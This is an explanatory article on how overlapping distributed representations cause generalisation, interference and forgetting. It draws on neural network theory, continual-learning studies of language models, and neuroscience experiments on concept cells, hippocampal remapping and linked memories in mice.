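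Self-attention retrieves patterns that come from the current text and exist only as activity, unlike the facts stored in the model's weights. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the resemblance between attention and memory in the cortex as a functional analogy, because the mathematics wasn't derived from a biological mechanism. A single operation in the attention formula can blend stored patterns or preserve individual ones, but this is weak evidence about how brains store beliefs.

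### Retrieving a pattern from noisy examples

*Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) analyses a case where blending is the right response. For example, a network might store 16 noisy examples of each of 100 original patterns, but none of the originals. Each pattern has 1,000 units, and an example matches its original on about 74% of them. Given another noisy example as a cue, the network makes one softmax update and then rounds each unit to +1 or −1.

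At a very low sharpness, the 1,500 or so examples of the wrong originals drown out the right ones. At a very high sharpness, the network returns the single closest example, with all its errors. In between, it averages mainly over the 16 examples of the right original, and the errors largely cancel. By Alemanno's formula, the output then matches the original on about 97% of the units, although the network has never received that original. The useful range of sharpness runs from about 0.013 to 0.085. (These values are small because the match scores go up to 1,000.)

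Within this range, adding originals barely affects accuracy, whereas it steadily reduces accuracy in a Hopfield network that uses weights between pairs of units. The range widens as the number of units increases. Krotov and Hopfield had observed a related shift in a network trained on handwritten digits. At low powers, each learned memory was a fragment that many digits could share, and at high powers it was closer to a blurred whole digit. They associated whole prototypes with high powers, but *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found that the original Hopfield network, with a power of 2, can also settle into prototypes.

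Alemanno's result depends on making only one update. When the network repeats the update until it settles, it usually ends at one of the stored examples instead of the original. In a test with 4,000 units and 16 examples of each original, repeated updates recovered the original only if each example matched it on at least about 86% of the units. With the same memories and sharpness, a network can therefore produce a blend after one update and a particular memory after several.

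The favourable range is also derived from random patterns. On real images of handwritten digits and clothing, Alemanno found the best accuracy at a sharpness beyond the point where, in theory, the network focuses on a single example. Real categories contain distinct subtypes, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, and an average over all of them may resemble none of them.

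## How learning one fact changes others

A network that stores many facts in the same weights can't change those weights for one fact without affecting others. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions, and who will probably then think it more likely that gorillas do too. This happens automatically in a distributed network, because it represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns of activity. The change is useful only if gorillas do like onions.

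### Generalisation and interference

Suppose that one output unit stands for "likes onions", and that its activation is the weighted sum of the activations in an animal's pattern. An error-correcting rule changes the weights in proportion to the network's mistake:

Δw = η(t − w·c)c

Here c is the chimpanzee pattern, w is the list of weights, w·c is the network's current answer, t is the right answer and η is the learning rate. If g is the gorilla pattern, the same weight change moves the answer for gorillas by

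η(t − w·c)(c·g)

For patterns of length 1, the answer for chimpanzees moves by η(t − w·c), so the answer for gorillas moves c·g times as far. If the overlap c·g is 0.8 and the network starts with an answer of 0 for every animal, learning to give 1 for chimpanzees will make it give 0.8 for gorillas. It will still give 0 for any animal whose pattern doesn't overlap with the chimpanzee's.

When a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns, teaching it that chimpanzees like onions also makes it more likely to infer that gorillas do. This is generalisation if gorillas do like onions and interference if they don't, but the calculation is the same in both cases. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns would prevent both the interference and the generalisation.

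Suppose the network now learns that the right answer for gorillas is 0. The correction of 0.8 also lowers the answer for chimpanzees by 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, to 0.36. If the network is then trained on the two facts in turn, each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.64. After ten rounds it gives 0 for gorillas and 0.99 for chimpanzees. To keep both facts, the network has to keep training on the old one while it learns the new one.

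A person could reach the same conclusion about gorillas by reasoning that apes tend to eat similar things, so the onion example doesn't show that people's beliefs overlap in this way. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that a local network can also generalise if activity spreads between the units for similar concepts. A distributed network generalises without this extra process, and preventing it from generalising takes extra work.

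### From one ape to all apes

Suppose the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions. Liking onions now looks like a peculiarity of chimpanzees, so the person should think it less likely that gorillas like them. Hinton and colleagues explain how a network can reach this result if each ape's pattern has one part shared by all apes and another that distinguishes it from the others.

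A single fact about chimpanzees doesn't show whether it applies to apes in general, so learning it changes the weights from both the part of the pattern that apes share and the part specific to chimpanzees. Learning later facts then shifts the knowledge from one part to the other. In the table's example, the patterns for any two apes overlap by 0.8, and the network trains on all the facts until it answers correctly.

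| What the network has learned | Chimpanzee answer from the shared part | Chimpanzee answer from the distinctive part | Answer for gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chimpanzees do, gibbons and orangutans don't | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| All three do | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The estimate for gorillas falls in the second case but stays above zero, as Hinton and colleagues expected. The answer for chimpanzees is 1 in every row, so someone who asked only about chimpanzees would conclude that nothing had changed. A model with one number for each belief would have the same value for chimpanzees throughout, and would leave out the shift that determines the network's answer for an ape it wasn't trained on.

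### Catastrophic interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how much a network can forget when it stops practising old facts. In one experiment, described in French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 2. Its accuracy on the first set dropped to 20% within five rounds, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

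People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn a new adjective for each nonsense syllable. People could still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list to use. It lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

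French argues that the main cause of forgetting is overlap between the network's internal patterns. He reduced the overlap by "sharpening" the patterns, slightly raising the activity of the most active units and lowering the rest. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many items, but networks with such sparse patterns were worse at generalising to new items. Interference also depends on the network's earlier training. McRae and Hetherington found that it disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new items then resembled those the network had already learned.

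A network that answers wrongly may not have lost the fact completely. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn facts it seemed to have forgotten, and often found that it needed very little training. Some trace of the old facts must have survived in the weights. Later work showed that not all forgetting is this easy to reverse.

French suggests that animals may sometimes forget catastrophically too. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Other rats that first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. According to French, one reasonable interpretation is that learning the 8-second delay after the 40-second one had erased the earlier learning, while mixed training had produced different representations.

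### A fast system and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals' brains reduce this problem by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only slightly with each experience and gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The theory is now called complementary learning systems.

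The hippocampus can learn quickly because two similar events may share few of its neurons. Its patterns are sparse, and its neurons respond to specific combinations of things. In the onion example, if the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlapped by 0.05 instead of 0.8, correcting the answer for gorillas would lower the answer for chimpanzees by only 0.0025. But learning about chimpanzees would also raise the answer for gorillas by only 0.05. A brain with only this kind of storage would remember individual facts well but learn little about apes in general.

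The neocortex, by contrast, is good at generalizing. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly demonstrated this with a network, originally designed by David Rumelhart, that learns facts about plants and animals. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it should activate "grow", "move" and "fly". If the network learns that a sparrow is a bird, it also gives the right answers about sparrows for everything that robins and canaries have in common. Where robins and canaries differ, its answer for sparrows is a compromise between the two. This resembles blending, but the network can still answer questions about robins and canaries separately.

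They then taught the network about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. When they presented only penguins, the network learned about them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. (Its answers about fish improved slightly.) When they mixed penguins in with the rest of the training examples, learning took much longer but hardly interfered with what the network already knew.

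A brain can't wait for every old experience to happen again, so the theory needs another source of mixed examples. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus supplies them by replaying its stored patterns during rest and sleep, and when a person recalls an event. Each replay changes the neocortex slightly. In their account, this is why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones, which the neocortex has had time to learn. Recordings from rats supported part of the proposal, because hippocampal neurons that had been active together while the animals explored tended to be active together again during sleep. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this activity trained the neocortex.

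People may also avoid interference by keeping tasks separate, as well as by mixing old and new examples. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, report that people learn several tasks better one after another than mixed together, whereas standard deep networks do the opposite. Their network reproduced the human result with two changes. Its signal for the current task faded slowly, so frequent switching caused confusion, and a Hebbian rule linked each task to its own set of internal units. The two tasks then had orthogonal patterns, so they didn't interfere. Unlike replay, this solution protects each task by giving up sharing between them.

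### Small changes in weights, sudden changes in concepts

Children can go for a long time without changing how they group things and then regroup them quickly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that a network can do this too, even if every change to its weights is tiny.

They analysed a network with two layers of weights and no thresholds, so its output is W₂W₁x for an input x. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as flying. They divided the relation between items and properties into independent distinctions, which they call modes. One distinction separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers. A distinction is strong if it accounts for much of the variation in the items' properties. The distinction between animals and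 plants is stronger than the finer ones because it applies to more items.

The network learns each distinction separately, according to the equation

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / [exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀]

Here a(t) is how much of the distinction the network has learned at time t, s is the distinction's strength and the final value of a, a₀ is the small starting value, and τ sets the timescale. The equation describes an S-shaped curve whose rate of growth is 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow at first because each layer's learning depends on the other layer's weights, and both layers start with small weights. It speeds up as the weights grow and slows again when little error remains. A network with only one layer of weights doesn't have this delay and learns all the distinctions at about the same rate.

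Suppose the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 2, the distinction between birds and fish has a strength of 1, and both start at 0.001. The table shows how much of each the network has learned.

| Time (multiples of τ) | Animals and plants, two layers | Birds and fish, two layers | Either distinction, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 86% |
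| 3 | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The two-layer network almost finishes learning to separate animals from plants before it makes much progress in separating birds from fish. Smaller starting weights make these changes look more abrupt. If the starting value is 0.000001, the network takes almost twice as long to learn half of the first distinction, but it still takes about 1.1τ to go from 10% to 90%.

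Between these transitions, the network can give wrong answers that nothing in its training data supports. Suppose it is learning about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and only the canary can fly. The average over all four items adds 0.25 to its answer to whether a salmon can fly, because one of the four can fly. The distinction between animals and plants adds another 0.25, because the only flyer is an animal. The distinction between birds and fish subtracts 0.5, which brings the answer to 0. Before the network learns this last distinction, its answer can rise to nearly 0.5. Its total error keeps falling even while its answer about salmon gets worse. Saxe and colleagues suggest that children may say that worms have bones for a similar reason.

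The equation assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge and that its inputs are uncorrelated, so it doesn't describe how an adult revises an established belief. Saxe and colleagues show that a more realistic network learns the distinctions in the same order, but their comparison with children is qualitative. Even so, the result weakens one argument for particulate beliefs. A sudden change of mind doesn't show that a discrete unit has been replaced, because gradual changes to overlapping weights can also cause a sudden change of mind.

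### Forgetting in language models

Finetuning, which means training a language model further after its initial training, can cause both unwanted generalisation and forgetting. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that a model that had learned a new fact sometimes applied it in unrelated contexts. In tests with 1,320 short texts, the probability the model assigned to a text's key words before training on it predicted the size of this effect. Two changes to the training method reduced the effect by 50–95% without preventing the model from learning the new texts.

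Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derived a rule for forgetting that has the same form as the one for chimpanzees and gorillas. In a simple network, training on new facts changes the activity hₐ that represents an old fact a by an amount proportional to

−Σ (k_b·kₐ)δ_b

Here kₐ is the cue for the old fact, k_b is the cue for a new one, δ_b is the error signal for the new fact, and the sum covers all the new facts. The more an old cue overlaps with the new ones, the more its activity changes.

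Cues for similar questions share some features, such as the words "the hometown of". If the errors for the new facts also have something in common, training on them moves the activity for all the old facts in the same direction. This shift can make the model give wrong answers while preserving the differences between the old facts. Changes specific to each fact also build up, but more slowly.

Palit and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on invented biographies. Hometowns, employers and other details came from one half of a list of possible answers for people in group A, and from the other half for people in group B. After the model learned both groups, the researchers trained it only on new people whose details came from group B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of group A partly recovered, even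 though those people never reappeared in the training data. It then slowly declined.

The recovery happens because transformers rescale their activity to a fixed size. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the activity that distinguishes one fact from another. Once answering questions about the new people requires those distinctions, training reduces the shift, and the old facts become accessible again. Subtracting the average change in the model's output scores for group A removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When the new people's details came from both halves of the list, there was no collapse, only a slow decline in both groups.

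Palit and colleagues then finetuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, the model's recall of old facts again collapsed and then partly recovered. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, recall didn't recover. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts. Removing the largest component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases. Generalisation and interference are again linked, because the shift that helps the model guess new answers also hides old ones. But the two sets of new facts differed in other ways, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

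### Learning one fact after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on each fact using either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including questions, consequences and contrasts with ordinary knowledge. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples. With another set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

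O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten more, and varied the method for each stage. How well the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. The table shows how often it still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| First fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
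| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a belief survives can therefore depend more on what someone learns next than on how well they learned the belief. However, repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so varied examples may help partly because they cause smaller updates. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on an unrelated set of questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts.

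As in the earlier experiments on relearning, some forgotten facts had left a trace. In 54 cases where the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it still assigned a higher probability to a statement of that fact than it had before learning it. Typically, 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This looks more like one fact being recalled in place of another than like two facts blending. But O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the higher probability doesn't prove that the model could recover the fact and use it.

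An extra penalty during training, meant to make successive updates more orthogonal, reduced their average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a clear benefit. The updates barely overlapped even without the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove. Two nearly orthogonal updates can still affect the same answers, because later layers combine their effects.

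Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found another cause of forgetting that doesn't require old and new facts to be similar. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Whenever training makes one token more likely, it makes the others less likely. Training therefore always pushes down the probability of a token that never appears, and Adam, a standard training algorithm, turns these small pushes into full-sized changes. Adjusting one of Adam's settings for the output weights reduced the forgetting.

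When Han and colleagues edited those weights afterwards, they could recover less than 5% of what was lost. Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts in OLMo 2 by undoing part of the update throughout the model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the edits involved different weights and Han and colleagues studied new data that left out much of the model's vocabulary.

### Limiting updates to a few weights

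If shared weights cause forgetting, one remedy is to change fewer of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but for each token the model retrieves only the very small fraction of slots whose keys match best.

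Using few slots at a time wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, because some slots, such as those that help with grammar, are useful for almost any text. Lin and colleagues therefore compared how often the model used each slot for the new fact with how often it used that slot for ordinary text. At each step, they updated only the 500 slots that were most specific to the new fact.

They trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. The table compares their method with finetuning all the weights and with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights.

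| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Finetuning all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the others. Lin and colleagues used the best-performing training algorithm for each method, which accounts for some of the difference in forgetting, but the model still forgot less with the sparse method when all three used the same algorithm. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and also found less forgetting than with finetuning all the weights. They chose slots based on how unexpected each slot's use was, which worked better than the original method on one set of questions and worse on another.

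Each fact in such a memory is still distributed across many slots. Lin and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots, and that updating as few as 25 slots was sometimes enough for the model to learn the answer. The method reduces sharing between facts. Neither group tested whether learning a fact about chimpanzees would still change the model's answers about gorillas, an ability that French's sparse networks partly lost.

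## How brains store and link overlapping memories

The hippocampus, the brain's fast learning system, uses only a small share of its neurons for each experience, much as sparse memory finetuning changes only a few slots for each fact. Recordings from living brains can show how small that share is, how much the groups of neurons used for different memories overlap, and how the overlap affects those memories.

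### Neurons that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Some of these electrodes can also record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported that some of these neurons respond to very different pictures of the same person or landmark. The best known fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. A later paper, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, described a neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Researchers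 now call such neurons concept cells.

Each concept must have a great many concept cells, even though these cells look like a local code, because researchers find them regularly. Suppose each person or landmark had only one neuron, and researchers recorded 100 neurons out of a billion while showing pictures of 100 familiar people and places. The chance that any of the recorded neurons belonged to any of those pictures would be about one in 100,000.

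Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the share of pictures that made each neuron respond to estimate that about half a percent of the region's neurons respond to any one concept. If the region has around a billion neurons, that is roughly five million. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them. The true share could well be lower, because electrodes easily miss neurons that rarely fire and researchers tend to choose pictures that the patient knows. On this estimate the code is sparse but still distributed in both senses, since each item activates many neurons and each neuron responds to many items.

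The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has defended a local reading of the same recordings. On his view, many neurons can stand for the same person as spare copies, and a neuron that stands for one person may still respond a little to others. In the Jets and Sharks network, for example, a cue for Ken also partly activates the units for similar men. Responses to a second item, which are fairly common, therefore don't refute a local code. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not for Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. *A theory of the brain*, which argues for local codes, lists a neuron that responded to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake.

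Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects that Bowers shows only that local codes are possible, which is weak evidence that brains use them. The responses are also hard to interpret, because a neuron may fire for what a patient is thinking about instead of what is on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells from twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the cells also responded to other pictures, after a delay, but only when the patient had to compare those pictures with the concept that the cell usually responds to. A response to Kudrow could likewise mean that the neuron helps to represent both actresses, or that Kudrow reminded the patient of Aniston.

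Recordings from many neurons at once avoid some of this ambiguity. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 neurons in 25 patients who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program trained to recognise a category from the neurons' activity could also recognise it when the patients saw new examples, which would have been impossible if related items had no neurons in common. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed 721 neurons from patients who had to remember pictures from five categories. In the study's preprint, an average of 72% to 81% of a patient's recorded neurons helped to identify any one category, though patients differed widely. Each neuron helped only a small part of the time.

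This doesn't contradict the half-percent estimate, because categories are broader than individuals. Even if some neurons stand for categories and others for individuals, as someone who favours local codes could argue, memories would still share neurons, because a neuron that stands for "animal" takes part in remembering every animal. Gabora's argument depends on that sharing, not on what any single neuron stands for.

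Concept cells also hold only part of a memory. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that these neurons mostly do not encode what a person looks or sounds like, and that a full memory combines them with sensory details in the neocortex. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes how retrieval by content might work. A face activates some of the neurons for a person, a spoken name activates others, and either group can activate the rest. Neither a neuron for Aniston nor a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is a belief about the thing it represents.

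### Abrupt switches and gradual change

If memories are network attractors, an ambiguous cue should bring back one memory or the other, not a mixture. Researchers have tested this in rats and mice by recording the hippocampus's place cells. When the animal moves to a different enclosure, some place cells fall silent, others start to fire and others fire in a new spot, a change called remapping. Most of these experiments involve two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Neurons in CA3 have many connections with each other, as in a Hopfield network, while those in CA1 have far fewer. *Distinct ensemble codes in hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1* (2004) found that CA3 used distinct sets of neurons for different rooms even when the enclosures in them were alike. In CA1 the sets overlapped, more so when the enclosures were similar.

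In *Attractor Dynamics in the Hippocampal Representation of the Local Environment*, Wills, Lever and colleagues (2005) trained six rats in a square enclosure and a circular one that also differed in colour and texture. By the end of the first day, 48 of 52 CA1 place cells fired differently in the two. The rats then spent three days in a single adjustable enclosure that was sometimes square and sometimes circular, and most cells kept their separate patterns. The researchers excluded two rats that did not show the required remapping and tested the other four in octagons that ranged from nearly square to nearly circular.

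Of the 33 cells that had distinguished the square from the circle, 28 switched abruptly somewhere along the series. In the rat with the most recorded cells, 17 cells had different patterns for the two shapes, and almost all of them switched between the same two octagons. A cell could switch at any of five points. If the 17 cells had switched independently and at random, the chance of all of them switching at the same point would have been 0.2¹⁶, or less than one in 100 billion. In two of the rats, the cells' switching points moved together when the researchers repeated the series. The same octagon could therefore produce the square's pattern on one occasion and the circle's on another.

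In *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in “Morphed” Environments*, Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005) ran a very similar experiment and found gradual change in both CA3 and CA1. Different cells changed at different points in the series, so intermediate shapes produced intermediate patterns. In CA3, the pattern for a shape also depended on which shapes the rat had just been in. As a result, the patterns for the square and the circle became more alike than when rats met only those two shapes, which is a step towards blending, although they remained distinct.

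Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues (2018), in *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, identify several differences between the two experiments that could explain the conflict.

| | Wills and colleagues | Leutgeb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for square and circle | different cells, or the same cells in different spots | mostly the same cells in the same spots, firing at different rates |
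| Order of square and circle in training | alternating | random |
| Order of the shapes in between | mixed | step by step |
| Change along the series | abrupt, cells together | gradual, cells separately |

Plitt and Giocomo (2021), in *Experience-dependent contextual codes in the hippocampus*, showed that an animal's past experience can produce either result. Twelve mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor. The wall pattern, the background colour and the colour of some towers could vary together between two versions of the corridor, labelled here as 0 and 1. During the first seven sessions, six of the mice saw intermediate corridors on fewer than 4% of their runs, while the other six saw them on 60%. From the eighth session onwards, Plitt and Giocomo compared CA1 responses in the two groups, using a microscope that recorded up to 3,657 neurons at a time.

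In the mice that had rarely seen corridors in between, the cells kept the pattern for corridor 0 until the corridor reached a value somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, and then switched together to the pattern for corridor 1. In the other mice, the pattern changed gradually. Plitt and Giocomo explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, which combines what an animal senses with how often it has met each possibility:

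P(corridor | view) ∝ P(view | corridor) × P(corridor)

A simplified example with five corridors shows the effect. The corridors are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a mouse's view of them is typically off by 0.25. One mouse has seen the middle three on only 4% of its runs, and the other has seen all five equally often. The table gives each mouse's best estimate, averaged over the possible corridors.

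| What the mouse senses | Estimate after few corridors in between | Estimate after many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

A small change in the middle of the scale moves the first mouse's estimate most of the way from one extreme to the other, while the second mouse's estimate stays close to what it senses. In 41 of 45 sessions, the recorded activity was closer to the prediction for the mouse's own group than to that for the other group. Near the switching point, neurons in mice from the first group sometimes produced the pattern for one extreme and sometimes that for the other, like a Hopfield network whose cue lies halfway between two memories.

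Plitt and Giocomo also reproduced both 2005 results in simulations, though they had to make assumptions about what the rats had experienced. Wills's rats had learned two enclosures that differed in several ways, which would make anything in between seem improbable. Leutgeb's rats had learned two shapes of the same box in the same place.

It is less clear what can be inferred about the brain's wiring from abrupt switching. In *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (2026), Colin Lever, who worked on the Wills experiment, still regards it as good evidence that memories are attractor states. But the model that Plitt and Giocomo fitted to their mice produced abrupt switches without the mutual excitation between neurons on which a Hopfield network depends. It used only sensory input, Hebbian learning, and competition that let only the most active neurons fire.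 Better evidence for settling is that, in some of the ambiguous octagons, the patterns kept moving towards the square's or the circle's for about two minutes. Wills and colleagues found this slow change surprising, and it was statistically clear in only one rat.

Both experience and the animal's task influence hippocampal patterns. *Adaptation of hippocampal spatial and contextual representations to task structure* (2025) reports that the patterns for places and contexts adapted to the task when mice had to learn which virtual corridor offered a reward. *The relevance of context in memory tasks* (2025) found that the amount of remapping depends on whether the context matters for what the animal has to do. The same two enclosures may therefore have nearly separate patterns in one animal and similar patterns in another.

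### Memories formed on the same day

Some of the same neurons represented even very different corridors. In the mice that had rarely seen intermediate corridors, about 6.1% of the recorded neurons were place cells in both extreme corridors, compared with the 4.8% expected if each corridor's place cells were chosen at random. This small excess could be a useless leftover, or it could connect the two memories.

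In *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016) had mice explore three different boxes, A, B and C. The mice explored A a week before C, and B five hours before C. The researchers recorded which CA1 neurons were active using a miniature microscope on each mouse's head. Each box activated about the same number of neurons, but more neurons were active in both B and C than in both A and C. In an interview reported by PsyPost, Denise Cai said there was 20% more overlap.

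One explanation researchers have tested is that a neuron stays more excitable for some hours after helping to store a memory, which makes it more likely to join the next memory the animal forms. *Intrinsic Neural Excitability Biases Allocation and Overlap of Memory Engrams* shows in a simulated network that this can be enough to link memories. Two contexts presented six hours apart came to share neurons and connections, while two presented 24 hours apart were stored in separate groups of neurons. In mice, an immune molecule called CCR5 helps to end the period of linking, as Liu, Xu and Li (2022) report in *Segregating memories*, a commentary on work by Shen and colleagues.

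The overlap was accompanied by a change in behaviour. Two days after the mice explored C, Cai and colleagues returned them to it and shocked them. The mice later froze as much in B, where they had never been shocked, as in C. They froze much less in A.

The memories of B and C were linked but separate. Cai and colleagues put some mice in B every day for five days without a shock, which should have reduced their fear of C if the two memories had blended into one. These mice froze in C as much as mice that had spent the five days in an unrelated box, whereas five days in C itself did reduce the fear of C.

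CA1 neurons become less excitable with age, so the researchers tested the explanation by repeating the experiment in older mice. In mice aged 14 to 18 months, the overlap was no greater after five hours than after a week, and fear did not spread from C to B, although these mice learned about a single box as well as young mice did. The researchers then gave some older mice a designed receptor in a small proportion of their CA1 neurons, and a drug that makes those neurons more excitable. Mice that received the drug before exploring each box later froze more in the box without the shock than mice that received it only before the second. This is evidence that shared neurons cause the link, though the drug may also have strengthened the memory of the first box.

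*Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025) found the same difference between five hours and seven days in 4,599 neurons from the retrosplenial cortex, a region outside the hippocampus that also stores contexts. It connects the linking of memories to changes on particular dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Two memories could therefore share parts of neurons as well as whole neurons. *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity* reports behavioural evidence that people also link memories formed close together in time, but nobody has yet shown that these linked memories share neurons.

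These links depend on timing, not content. The boxes were designed to be different, and the mice linked B with C because they had explored both on the same day. The overlap between the memories came from this coincidence, not from the shared features Gabora assumes, and it made the mice fear a harmless box.

### Silencing the shared neurons

A correlation between overlap and linking does not show whether recalling each memory also requires the shared neurons. Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, answered this question by switching those neurons off.

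Their mice first learned two unrelated fears. They drank saccharin solution and then received an injection that made them ill, so they learned to avoid saccharin. A few days later, they learned to freeze at a tone that signaled a shock. In three further sessions, the researchers played the tone whenever the mice began to lick the saccharin. After that, saccharin alone made the mice freeze, although it had never come with a shock. Mice that had tasted saccharin in those sessions without hearing the tone froze less.

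Yokose and colleagues counted the shared neurons using two genes that neurons switch on when they are active. The products of one gene are visible in the nucleus a few minutes later, and those of the other about half an hour later. If a mouse tastes saccharin and hears the tone some 25 minutes later, researchers can tell from these products which neurons responded to each. In the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear, 15.2% of the neurons active for either memory were active for both. The figure was 9.1% in mice that had not heard the tone with the saccharin, and 8.2% in mice that had stayed in their home cages.

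Silencing only the shared neurons took a two-step genetic method:

1. Neurons that were active when the mouse heard the tone made an enzyme.
2. A day later, neurons that were active when the mouse tasted saccharin could make a light-sensitive protein, but only if they had made the enzyme as well.

Yellow light then silenced the neurons with the protein, which were the ones that had been active both times. While the light was on, saccharin caused much less freezing, but the mice still avoided saccharin and still froze at the tone. When the light was off again, saccharin went back to causing more freezing.

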